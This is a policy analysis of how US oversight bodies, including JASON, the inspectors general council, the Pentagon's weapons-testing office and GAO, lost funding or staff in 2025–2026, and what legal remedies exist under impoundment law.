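Section 222 does not mention expiry, and in 2019 the Pentagon let JASON's contract expire rather than terminating it. On a narrow reading, officials could again cancel a request for bids a few days before a contract ran out without having to notify Congress. On a broader reading, letting the last contract lapse without a successor arguably ends the "arrangement" for continuing advice that the section describes. The text also gives the narrow reading some support, because it lists a contract as one form the arrangement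 may take. On either reading, the secretary need only "seek to" engage JASON, and the section does not oblige any agency to order a study.

The section guaranteed little in practice. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON for fiscal 2021, according to FAS. The House added $3 million for overhead, and that year's defence authorization act included the money. JASON still needed Congress to appropriate it and an official willing to spend it.

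In March 2021 the Pentagon awarded MITRE, the only bidder, a new open-ended contract worth up to $46,980,753. The Pentagon committed no money when it signed, and several agencies could use the contract, as they had used the old one.

### What followed the May 2026 notice

By early 2026, agencies had nearly reached the contract's spending ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, a commercial database record of the contract, shows them using 98% of it. In GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026), a notice posted on 10 March, the Pentagon said it needed to raise the ceiling and extended the period for placing orders from 31 March to 27 August.

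On 21 May the Pentagon published a "sources sought" notice, with replies due by 4 June. An agency uses such a notice to find out who could do a job, but does not invite bids or commit to a contract. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, the Pentagon planned to consider only university-affiliated research centres and federally funded research and development centres, because of "the need for unbiased research". MITRE makes nearly all its money from running federally funded centres, so the restriction probably suits it.

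No successor contract has come to light since then. The 27 August deadline applies to new orders, and work already ordered can generally continue, so JASON did not have to shut that day. The management order that began on 1 March 2026 runs until 28 February 2027. This gives JASON more time than it had in 2019, when the management order outlasted the open-ended contract by only one month. But no agency can order a new study through the contract unless the Pentagon has extended the ordering period again or signed a successor.

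If the 180-day rule in section 222 covers a lapse, and Congress has not changed the rule since 2019, the Pentagon would have had to notify Congress by 1 September 2026 before letting JASON's management order expire at the end of February 2027. If the rule covers only terminations, the Pentagon can let the order expire without notifying Congress.

### Project Meridian

On 30 September 2026, while JASON's next contract was unsettled, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned a very different group of outside advisers, "Project Meridian: The Future of Warfare", to identify the weapons and technologies that American forces will need. The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) names Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich as the project's co-leaders. Musk runs SpaceX and Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril, and both companies sell to the Pentagon. Gingrich was Speaker of the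 House when Congress closed OTA.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) sued on 2 November. Their *Complaint* (2026) relies on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires panels that include people from outside the government to have a charter and a balanced membership, and to open their meetings and records to the public. The groups allege that Project Meridian has met in private at least twice without complying. They also object that it has no member to weigh the risks of relying on AI in military action. Public Citizen and POGO have long campaigned against Pentagon spending, and the complaint suggests that one of the plaintiffs could supply the missing point of view.

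In response to the charge of conflicts of interest, the Defense Department says that MITRE applies safeguards. Scott Amey of POGO told Federal News Network, in *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026), that officials were trying to present the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service". That description could decide the case, because in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990) a federal appeals court held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not cover a panel that a private contractor had set up to advise the Food and Drug Administration. Project Meridian looks different, since Hegseth created it by memorandum and, according to the complaint, the department's leaders direct it.

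JASON also works through MITRE and holds no public meetings, but its members choose one another, and in 2002 they risked closure to keep that right. Congress wrote the advisory committee rules for panels that officials set up themselves, which need balance and openness to protect the independence that JASON protects by choosing its own members. If the department wins by treating Project Meridian as a contractor's service, it could pick its own advisers and keep their work from the public.

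The three groups want the court to cancel Hegseth's memorandum and stop the panel's work until the panel follows the act. Hegseth has asked for final recommendations by 28 January 2027. A ruling after that date would come too late to open the meetings that produced them, but the court could still bar the department from acting on the recommendations.

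## Holding back money that is already available: the inspectors general council, 2025 and 2026

JASON lost its work because the Pentagon declined to commit new money. The inspectors general council closed on 1 October 2025 because OMB would not let it spend money already in its own account, which was enough to cover more than a year's running costs.

### What the council does and who pays for it

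Congress created the council in 2008 to handle work that dozens of inspectors general would otherwise each do alone. The council's *Congressional Budget Justification* for fiscal 2026 lists 34 full-time posts, 14 of them in training. More than 10,600 students enrolled in its classes and events in fiscal 2024. Other staff run the council's websites and support its Integrity Committee, which looks into misconduct complaints against inspectors general and their senior aides.

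The council's main website, Oversight.gov, holds more than 30,000 reports from across the government. By autumn 2025 the council also hosted the public websites of 28 individual offices. House Oversight Democrats (2025) list all 28, including the offices at the Justice and Energy departments, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The council offered this service partly so that inspectors general could control their own pages without relying on the departments they audit. But it made all 28 sites dependent on the council's money, and therefore on OMB.

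The council planned to spend $22.5 million in fiscal 2026: $10.9 million on its own operations, $6.7 million on training, $1.85 million on Oversight.gov and $3 million on data analytics. It asked Congress for only $1.85 million directly. Most of its money comes from 72 inspector general offices, each contributing in proportion to its budget, for a total of about $15.3 million a year. Tuition and other fees bring in roughly another $2 million.

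The offices usually pay for each fiscal year of the council's work during the second half of the previous one, so most of the money in its fund on 1 October 2025 was their payments for fiscal 2026.

OMB's deputy director for management is also the council's executive chair. According to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, members have to contribute only if that official authorizes it. OMB could apparently also cut the council's funding by withholding this authorization, although it assumed in its later apportionments that the contributions would continue.

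### Seven weeks without money

OMB staff told the council of their "policy decision" on 26 September 2025. The next day the council wrote to four congressional committees. The Daily Herald's *Trump administration moves to defund inspector general watchdog group* quotes the council's warning that it would have to furlough 25 permanent employees.

Some of the first objections came from the president's own party. *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog council* (Bogardus, 2025) described "rare concern" about a White House action involving inspectors general from James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee. On 29 September, Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Charles Grassley wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought (Senator Grassley's office, 2025). They asked for answers by 3 October on who had made the decision,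 what legal authority OMB was relying on, and why it could not review the council while the council stayed open. According to the watchdog groups that later sued, OMB had issued no formal explanation by mid-December.

On 1 October the council sent its staff home and stopped its training. Oversight.gov went offline, and so did the council's own site, which had the only online form for complaints about inspectors general. Many of the hosted sites showed only a notice that the site was down because of "a lack of apportionment of funds". Some offices put up basic replacements, but House Oversight Democrats complained that these lacked past reports and gave whistleblowers fewer ways to report in confidence.

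The council closed because OMB withheld its funds, not because of the 43-day government shutdown that began the same day. The council's no-year money was still available, and OMB had announced its decision five days earlier. Collins and Grassley wrote in advance that any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision not to apportion available funds".

OMB's treatment of the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee supports them. The committee, a part of the council that tracks emergency relief spending, had separate money that OMB had also not apportioned. On 30 September OMB released $5 million to it, enough for the first quarter. OMB could have done the same for the rest of the council. After the government reopened on 12 November, the council stayed closed for another six days.

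The shutdown makes the damage harder to measure, because many of the auditors and investigators who use the council's services were probably furloughed for most of the same period. The loss to outsiders is clearer. In CREW's *Lawsuit filed to protect crucial watchdogs from Trump-Vance administration assault*, Scott Amey of POGO said the closure had cut his organization off from reports and systems it used regularly. Nobody has published a count of the complaints people didn't make. The Integrity Committee received 3,471 messages in fiscal 2024, which led to 141 cases. At that rate, seven weeks would bring about 470 messages and 19 cases, though some people may have just delayed their complaints.

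OMB released the first money on 18 November. Grassley credited pressure from himself and Collins. The groups that sued suspect that OMB acted because the law that reopened the government barred federal layoffs until 30 January 2026. OMB gave the council money for salaries and expenses until exactly that date, which makes the groups' explanation more likely than Grassley's, although the senators' pressure may have helped.

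### What OMB released

The first apportionment (OMB, 2025) shows $27.561 million available. Of this, $24.602 million was left over from contributions and fees, and $2.959 million from earlier direct appropriations. OMB released $4.287 million for the first quarter and put the other $23.274 million, or 84%, on a line headed "Apportioned in FY 2027". That money stayed in the council's fund, but the council could not use it in fiscal 2026 unless OMB revised the apportionment.

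The 30 January deadline, set in a footnote, probably limited the council more than the restriction to salaries, expenses and legally required payments, because salaries and expenses usually cover most of an agency's ordinary running costs. Because of the deadline, the council could not commit to a spring training course or to reimbursing an office for an investigation that might take a year.

According to a second footnote, the council was also receiving money under the stopgap law that had reopened the government. OMB releases stopgap money to agencies by an automatic formula, so the council could routinely receive Congress's small direct appropriation. But it could not receive its members' contributions, which need no annual vote, without an OMB official's approval.

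OMB then revised the apportionment three times. The second version added $3.1 million for January to March and dropped the 30 January deadline, according to *Inspectors General Council Fund* on OpenOMB, a website that republishes these records in readable form. OMB apparently issued this version after the watchdog groups sued in mid-December, since their complaint describes the first version as current.

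The third version added $3.4 million for April to June but left the last quarter at zero. According to OpenOMB, it counted a direct appropriation of $5.45 million, nearly three times what the council had asked Congress for. It also counted about $18 million that the council expected to collect from its members and students during the year.

In the fourth version, OMB finally released $2.2 million for July to September. According to OpenOMB, $1.4 million of that came from newly available money, mostly sums left over from old commitments, and OMB took the other $800,000 from the amount it had moved to fiscal 2027. The council now nominally had $55.378 million available. Of that, OMB had released about $14.4 million over the four quarters, plus $4.6 million that the council had to pass on to the pandemic committee for analytics, and had deferred $36.4 million.

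| Apportionment | Available | Released | Moved to the next fiscal year | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, second version | $46.9 million | $27.6 million | $19.3 million | 41% |
| Fiscal 2025, third version | $46.9 million | $19.0 million | $27.9 million | 59% |
| Fiscal 2026, first version | $27.6 million | $4.3 million | $23.3 million | 84% |
| Fiscal 2026, second version | $29.5 million | $7.4 million | $22.1 million | 75% |
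| Fiscal 2026, third version | $54.0 million | $16.8 million | $37.2 million | 69% |
| Fiscal 2026, fourth version | $55.4 million | $19.0 million | $36.4 million | 66% |

### How much of this was a cut

Much of the 66% moved into the next year was normal carryover for the council, which collects contributions a year ahead and so has to carry a large balance. In fiscal 2025, the final share was 59%, according to OpenOMB. The council's own plan for fiscal 2026 was to carry $19.0 million into fiscal 2027, including $3.9 million for emergencies and working capital. Figures in GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) show that the fund's opening balance exceeded the council's annual operating budget by at least $5 million in every year from 2021 to 2025.

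About $18.0 million of the $36.4 million that OMB deferred was money the council expected to collect during fiscal 2026. Most of that would have waited until 2027 anyway. Some of the other $18.4 million had built up before the closure. The council started fiscal 2026 with $29.5 million, $7.3 million more than it had forecast, after OMB approved moving $8.6 million out of fiscal 2025. The published record includes no reason for that change, and the council may have requested it because it was spending less than planned.

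Ordinary carry-over cannot explain the first apportionment. OMB counted no new collections in it, so nearly all of the $27.561 million was for running the council in fiscal 2026 or for its reserve. According to Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, OMB had released at least $18 million at the start of each of the previous four years. In fiscal 2026 it released nothing for seven weeks and then $4.287 million.

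The groups suing OMB calculate that $4.287 million was about 30% below the council's usual rate for October to January, but that period includes the weeks when the council was closed. For the roughly ten weeks that remained, the amount was slightly above the usual rate, although the council may have had unpaid bills from the closure. The council's worst problem in November was that it had no money for February onwards.

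Excluding analytics, the council had expected to spend $19.5 million over the full year, but OMB released $14.4 million, about a quarter less. The closure lasted seven weeks, or 13% of the year, so it alone could account for about half of the gap. The cut is not visible in the total release of $19.0 million, which nearly matches the final figure for fiscal 2025, because almost a quarter of the 2026 total went to the pandemic committee. These records show what OMB approved, not what the council requested. The plaintiffs believe that several staff left during the closure, and a smaller council may have asked for less.

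OMB also began releasing the money by the quarter in fiscal 2026. In fiscal 2025 it had approved sums for the whole year by activity, such as training or Oversight.gov. Under the quarterly releases, the council had no assurance of funds for the summer until the fourth version. Short-term releases are especially awkward for the council because it pays many training costs up front and recovers them later. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that the council was running fewer courses and investigations by December 2025, which means they think this is true but cannot yet prove it.

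OMB's decision did not save money in any direct sense either. What the council could not spend stayed in its fund.

### OMB's reasons and the case against the council

OMB gave its public reason in a statement for CBS News' *Trump administration to defund federal watchdog council*, saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" and that Americans would no longer fund this corruption.

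OMB's accusation of misconduct by inspectors general is a poor argument for closing the council, because the closure in October 2025 stopped the work of the committee that investigates such misconduct. OMB staff had also told the two senators' aides that the decision might be part of a review of the council, and Grassley reported in November that a review was under way. But he and Collins pointed out that OMB could have reviewed the council while it was open.

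House Republicans had a better case. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* says the committee had raised concerns about the Integrity Committee for five years. The Republicans asked GAO to examine the Integrity Committee in September 2024, a year before OMB withheld the money. GAO released its audit on 15 June 2026, and much of it was damning.

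Between October 2020 and March 2025, the Integrity Committee received 16,245 complaints, which produced 460 cases and 15 completed investigations. GAO examined five of the 15, which took between 427 and 1,246 days, though the law allows 150. The committee failed to give Congress 10 of the 73 progress updates it owed on them. It was missing 37 of the 90 monthly reports that the investigating offices should have sent, and it paid those offices' bills without recording any review of the expenses.

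GAO also found problems with how the committee screened complaints. Since January 2021, one programme manager had decided alone which complaints were frivolous, although the committee's standards required a lawyer to check those decisions. One person's mistake could therefore lead the committee to dismiss a valid complaint. In four of the five investigations, the committee's final report differed from the investigators' findings without explanation.

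Some of these failings arise because the committee borrows investigators from the council's member offices. Its officials told GAO that they struggled to find offices willing to prioritize the work. The arrangement also means that inspectors general investigate one another, and GAO found no record in the five cases that anyone had checked the investigators' independence. GAO chose those cases by judgement, so they may not be typical. The Justice Department and the Office of Special Counsel, which handles illegal personnel practices, also caused some of the delays. They screen complaints first and often missed their deadline of seven business days.

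None of this justifies OMB's decision. GAO published the audit almost nine months after OMB cut off the money, and it recommended closer supervision and better records. The council accepted all eight recommendations. A shortage of money would probably slow the investigations, because the council has to reimburse the offices that lend it staff. The investigations cost $1.2 million in 2023, $400,000 more than planned.

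### The bill to abolish the council

On 1 July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to the council's chair, Cheryl Mason, demanding "immediate action" on GAO's findings. The bill to abolish the council, H.R. 9725, the *Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General Oversight Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 16 July, only 15 days later. Its supporters relied on the GAO audit, according to *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

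Comer, who had objected when OMB closed the council, offered a rewritten version of the bill that would close it permanently. The two positions are consistent if he minded OMB acting without Congress more than losing the council.

Comer's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9725* (2026), would give most of the council's duties to OMB's director. OMB would set standards for the staff and inspections of inspectors general, mediate disputes between their offices and run Oversight.gov. The Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers would take over the council's classes and fund. The president, instead of the council's chair, would choose the head of the pandemic committee. The council's employees would lose their jobs unless their work moved elsewhere. The changes would take effect a year after the bill became law.

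The bill names no successor to the Integrity Committee, and it abolishes every function that it does not transfer. The Justice Department could still prosecute crimes by inspectors general, and the Office of Special Counsel could still pursue illegal personnel practices. No one would be designated to investigate other misconduct, such as gross waste or abuse of authority. The bill's supporters pointed to evidence that the committee investigates too slowly, but the bill would leave most of the committee's work undone. CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), which several non-profit groups signed, objects to the loss of the committee and asks the House to reject the bill.

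American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) argues that OMB lacks the expertise to train the staff of inspectors general, especially in law enforcement. That objection has less force against Comer's text, because the law enforcement training centres already host the council's academy for criminal investigators. The group's stronger argument is that OMB is part of the White House, and the council has sometimes had to warn Congress about the White House. In January 2025, the council's chair wrote to the president's personnel director that the mass dismissal of inspectors general did not meet the legal requirements. An OMB official would be unlikely to write such a letter. OMB would also set standards for auditors who examine programmes it helps to run.

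Comer's committee approved the bill shortly before the August recess, but by 24 September the full House had not scheduled a vote. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again in the next one. Former leaders of the council want the council reformed instead. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, reported in early September that a panel of them had made several recommendations.

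### The lawsuit and the money for fiscal 2027

Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, the Government Accountability Project and POGO sued OMB in a federal court in Maryland on 17 December 2025 to make it release the council's money. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the case as ongoing, and no ruling is known. OMB has since released money for the months after January, which meets part of the groups' demand and makes an emergency order harder to justify. The court has not yet decided whether OMB may lawfully withhold such money over a policy disagreement.

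The $36.4 million that OMB deferred became available for release again when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. It is about two and a half times what OMB let the council spend on its own work the year before. But the heading "Apportioned in FY 2027" is a weak assurance, because the council needs a new apportionment each year before it can spend carried-over money. The last apportionment for fiscal 2025 listed $27.9 million as "Apportioned in FY 2026", and OMB released none of it when that year began.

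## Shrinking an office without closing it

A partial cut is harder to notice than a closure like that of the inspectors general council, whose websites went offline. The office keeps its legal duties and goes on publishing reports, but with fewer staff. Its head has to cover fewer subjects, examine them less closely, or take longer. The law usually prescribes only part of an office's work, so the reviews most at risk are those done at the head's discretion.

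The best-documented case is the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed its tests. The armed services run their own tests, but DOT&E approves the plans for the most important ones, judges whether the weapons work under realistic combat conditions, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress.

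### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave the department seven days to send layoff notices and end all contractor support. DOT&E could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary of defense. Hegseth also put the office's senior executives on leave and brought in Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, to run it.

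Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that were slowing the delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), she and other members of Congress asked who had produced that estimate and put the budget cut at almost 80%, which implies that DOT&E had been spending roughly $380 million a year. Even at $250,000 a post, abolishing 96 posts would save only $24 million a year, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and the test programmes that DOT&E manages.

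Estimates of the staff cut vary with the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports the Pentagon's count of 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians, which makes the cut a little over half. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit that a Senate committee requested, counts 126 authorized civilian posts. By that count, the order abolished 76% of the civilian posts. Only 106 of the 126 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

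The department soon restored some of the posts. By January 2026, DOT&E had 45 civilian posts, 15 more than the 30 Hegseth had allowed. This suggests 30 people could not do even the reduced job.

Some of the damage came from losses other than staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organization, had supplied DOT&E with analysts and managed the Pentagon's test data. When work on its contract stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work. The order also abolished the senior executive deputies, who had ranked roughly level with a two-star general when they argued with the services about a weapon.

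### Which weapons DOT&E stopped watching

DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes whose testing it oversees. The list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. POGO gives the figures as 251 and 152 because it counts only programmes overseen for operational testing. The full list also includes programmes overseen only for live-fire testing, which measures how well a weapon destroys its target or survives a hit.

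The fall of 92 overstates how many weapons lost their independent tester, because DOT&E merged some entries and others dropped off when the Pentagon cancelled the programme or finished testing. The GBU-57, a very large bomb, came off the list after the Air Force dropped 14 of them in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. But DOT&E removed other programmes because it decided they no longer needed oversight, and GAO's published summary does not break down the 92 by reason. In fiscal 2024, by comparison, DOT&E removed 26 systems and added 25.

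The timing also raises doubts. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* notes that DOT&E shortened the list on the day of a Senate hearing for Amy Henninger, the nominee to run the office. There, she declined to promise that DOT&E would keep honouring congressional requests to watch particular programmes. The Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the Army's new rifle, was among the programmes that lost oversight of their operational testing, though DOT&E's annual report for that year still has a chapter on it.

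DOT&E must oversee the largest programmes, which the law defines mainly by cost. It has more discretion over weapons that the services develop through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more of these. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This gap existed before the staff cut, but a smaller staff makes it harder to close. DOT&E's "action officers", who each follow a set of programmes, told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for major weapons.

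### Did it only drop duplicated work?

Quade defended the new arrangement in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that closer work with the services would "eliminate duplicative efforts". If the old office had mostly repeated others' work, its useful output should have survived the cut, and at first it appears to have done so.

| DOT&E | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes on the oversight list at year's end | 265 | 173 |
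| Overall test strategies approved | 24 | 28 |
| Individual test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
| Reports evaluating a system | 29 | 28 |

DOT&E approved a third more test plans in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024 and published almost as many reports. It did not become more lenient, finding four of the 11 systems it judged for operational effectiveness (whether they could carry out their missions) fully effective, or 36%. Over the previous nine years, 53% had passed. The fiscal 2024 figures come from DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for that year.

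These figures are weak evidence for Quade's defence, however, because the old office did the work for the first eight months of fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September. A report published in August would often describe tests that the old office's staff had planned and watched. Fiscal 2026 will be the first full year under the smaller staff. A count of approved plans also doesn't measure how carefully anyone read them.

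DOT&E reached firm verdicts on the effectiveness of 11 systems in fiscal 2025, down from about 19 a year from fiscal 2016 to 2024. But the staff cut is probably not the main reason for the drop. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, DOT&E had too little data to judge at least one aspect of the system, because the services had sent the weapon into use early or had only begun testing it. Those gaps come mostly from the Pentagon's preference for speed, which Hegseth has defended openly. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. That is a better argument for the cut than duplication. Delivering a weapon late can also lead to deaths, and a military that needs drones this year may reasonably accept less testing, though it still needs someone to find out which risks it has accepted.

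GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee the remaining 173 programmes. Action officers said they had more programmes than before, some in fields they didn't know, and GAO found a particular shortage of expertise in electronic warfare. The lost staff had apparently done more than duplicate others' work, since those who stayed had to take over programmes they could not properly judge.

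Action officers also told GAO that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". This warning came from people whose own office had just lost most of its staff, though the letter from Warren and her colleagues attributes it to GAO. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office would have caught before the cuts. Such a case would be hard to find because the office that would normally document the defect is short of staff.

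The services' own testers could do some of the work, but they belong to the service that wants the weapon. Warren and her colleagues also say the services have been reducing their own testing and evaluation capacity. Congress told DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganization within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not done so by May 2026. Section 904 of that year's defence authorization act requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, but the secretary decides how much that is.

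On 30 July 2026 DOT&E also removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this "a proactive measure" to protect operational security, although the reports were unclassified and the law requires an unclassified version. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still online for anyone who knew the addresses, and republished them.

### What happened to the testing of AI

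The reorganization abolished the DOT&E directorate that handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The directorate's acting head, DOT&E's chief scientist and DOT&E's adviser on software and AI had sponsored the research for the Pentagon reported in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). The directorate's work may have continued after it was abolished. In fiscal 2025 DOT&E completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing whether AI systems survive attack. DOT&E's cyber assessment programme, whose skills partly overlap with those needed for AI, fell from 10 posts to 5 and was back to 9 by January 2026.

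*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report, says that measuring the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems takes specialists in software integration and data analysis. In the same chapter, DOT&E also promises a study of the expertise that the Pentagon's testers lack after "recent T&E workforce reductions".

AI makes a shortage of testers worse. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by officials who oversee earlier stages of testing, explains that methods for assessing AI are still emerging and that the models keep changing. A targeting system that passes its trials in March may have a new model by October and need testing again, whereas a tank would be much the same.

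DOT&E's annual summary does not count AI-enabled systems separately, so it doesn't show how many left the oversight list. The way the cut works gives some reason for concern, because an AI tool can be very important in combat but cost too little to count as a major programme, and the services may well buy it through a fast-track process. DOT&E would then oversee it only if it chose to, and a short-staffed office can take on fewer optional systems.

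### Fewer reports from inspectors general

Cuts at the offices of inspectors general have been shallower but have spread across the government. *Oversight diminished* (July 2026, revised August), a study by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, found that the average office in a Cabinet department lost 19% of its staff between December 2024 and May 2026. From October 2025 to March 2026 the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than it had averaged from 2020 to 2024. The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer audits.

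The Partnership took the output figures from the reports that inspectors general must send Congress every six months, and the staff figures from the government's personnel office. It averaged the departments' percentages, which apparently gives a small office as much weight as a large one. This may partly explain why its staffing figure is higher than Public Citizen's 12%, which covers inspectors general across the whole government. The study counts all reports equally regardless of scope, so a review of one field office counts the same as an audit of a national programme.

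The study cannot show that the staff cuts caused the fall in output. The 43-day shutdown of autumn 2025 took up almost a quarter of the six months studied. An office that stopped work throughout the shutdown and never caught up would have produced 24% less, about the same as the average fall in investigative reports and more than the fall in audits. The August revision allowed for the shutdown when judging how late the six-monthly reports were, but apparently not when counting audits and investigations. Trump had also fired most of the Cabinet departments' inspectors general, and new or acting heads may start fewer cases for reasons unrelated to staff numbers.

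The differences between departments are better evidence. The three offices that lost the most staff, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, between 54% and 59%. The shutdown affected most departments at once, so it does not easily explain why these three did so much worse. Investigations are mostly discretionary, which would explain why they fell further than audits. Still, three offices are a small sample, and political pressure could have both driven out staff and discouraged investigations.

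The White House shrank these offices without Congress's help. *Weakening the watchdogs*, an earlier Partnership analysis by Piper, found that Congress had kept their average funding from falling since fiscal 2024, while the average Cabinet office lost 10% of its staff in Trump's first year back. Departments can lay people off, leave posts unfilled or pay people to leave. For fiscal 2027, the president also asked for 12% less money on average for these offices than in 2024, with cuts of 28% at Interior and Justice. The Transportation Department's inspector general formally objected, as the law allows, telling Congress that a 13% cut would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

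### The threat to GAO's budget

In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the budget of GAO, which had audited the cuts at DOT&E, from $811.9 million to $415.4 million for fiscal 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 34 to 28, on party lines. Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025) reported that Senate appropriators kept GAO's budget level. The Senate's figure prevailed.

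The same House committee tried again in May 2026, with a smaller cut and the same 34 to 28 vote. Its fiscal 2027 bill would give GAO $611.9 million, a cut of about 25%. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, estimates that this could eliminate more than 1,000 jobs.

*House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul* (MeriTalk, 2025) reports that Democrats attributed the cut to White House anger at GAO's inquiries into impoundment. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2027 bill gives their explanation some support. Section 116 would stop GAO from suing over impounded money unless both chambers first passed a resolution allowing it. A committee that only wanted to save money or remove duplication would have had little reason to single out those lawsuits, which only GAO has the statutory power to bring on Congress's behalf.

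## What the law offers a body that has lost its money

GAO's power to sue over impounded money matters because a body that loses its funding can rarely sue to recover it. The available legal remedies depend on who cut the funding and how.

### When Congress votes no money

OTA had no legal claim against Congress in 1995, and its supporters could only ask for another vote. The 1972 act still gave the office duties, but the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation, so no judge could have ordered the government to keep paying OTA's staff.

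The Constitution limits Congress's power to punish particular people through a spending law. In the Lovett case of 1946, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on paying three named officials whom a House committee had accused of subversion, because the ban punished them without trial. This limit is narrow. When Congress barred federal money for ACORN, a network of community groups, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the ban was not punishment in the constitutional sense. Courts would probably rule the same way if Congress defunded an AI tester by name.

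### When the executive withholds money

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after President Nixon refused to spend large sums it had appropriated. The act lets a president withhold money in two ways, and both require a "special message" to Congress.

A deferral delays spending. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide to the law, deferrals are permitted only for the reasons that let OMB hold money in reserve, such as providing for contingencies or improving efficiency. Disagreement with a policy is not a permitted reason. A deferral cannot last beyond the end of the fiscal year.

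A rescission cancels money for good. The president may propose one for any reason, including policy, but only Congress can enact it. The president can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the proposal. Longer recesses don't count, so the wait can run well past 45 calendar days. If Congress has not passed a rescission bill by then, the executive must release the money.

When a president breaks these rules, the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can report the impoundment to Congress and later sue to release the money. The act requires GAO to wait 25 days of congressional session between giving notice and suing, which would be about half of the seven weeks that the inspectors general council was closed.

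GAO has hardly used its power to sue. It sued in 1975 over housing money and dropped the case once the government released the funds. According to Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump’s Illegal Impoundment*, GAO found in 2025 that the administration had illegally withheld money for programmes including Head Start, medical research and libraries. It brought no lawsuit that year. Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general ended in December 2025. A bipartisan congressional panel recommends candidates for the post, but the president nominates one, subject to Senate approval, and so has a say in who decides whether to sue over the president's own impoundments.

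### The president's constitutional argument

Trump and Vought have both called the act unconstitutional. In their view, an appropriation is a ceiling, and the president's executive power includes the power to spend less. Supporters point to earlier presidents who left money unspent, beginning with Thomas Jefferson, who put off buying gunboats in 1803. But Congress had authorized Jefferson to buy up to 15 boats, not ordered him to buy any.

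States, organizations and individuals brought more than 60 suits over money impounded under Nixon. Judges consistently held that a president must obey spending laws like any others, as Justice Elena Kagan recounted in a 2025 dissent. William Rehnquist, then a lawyer in Nixon's Justice Department and later chief justice, wrote in 1969 that a broad presidential power to withhold appropriated money had support in "neither reason nor precedent".

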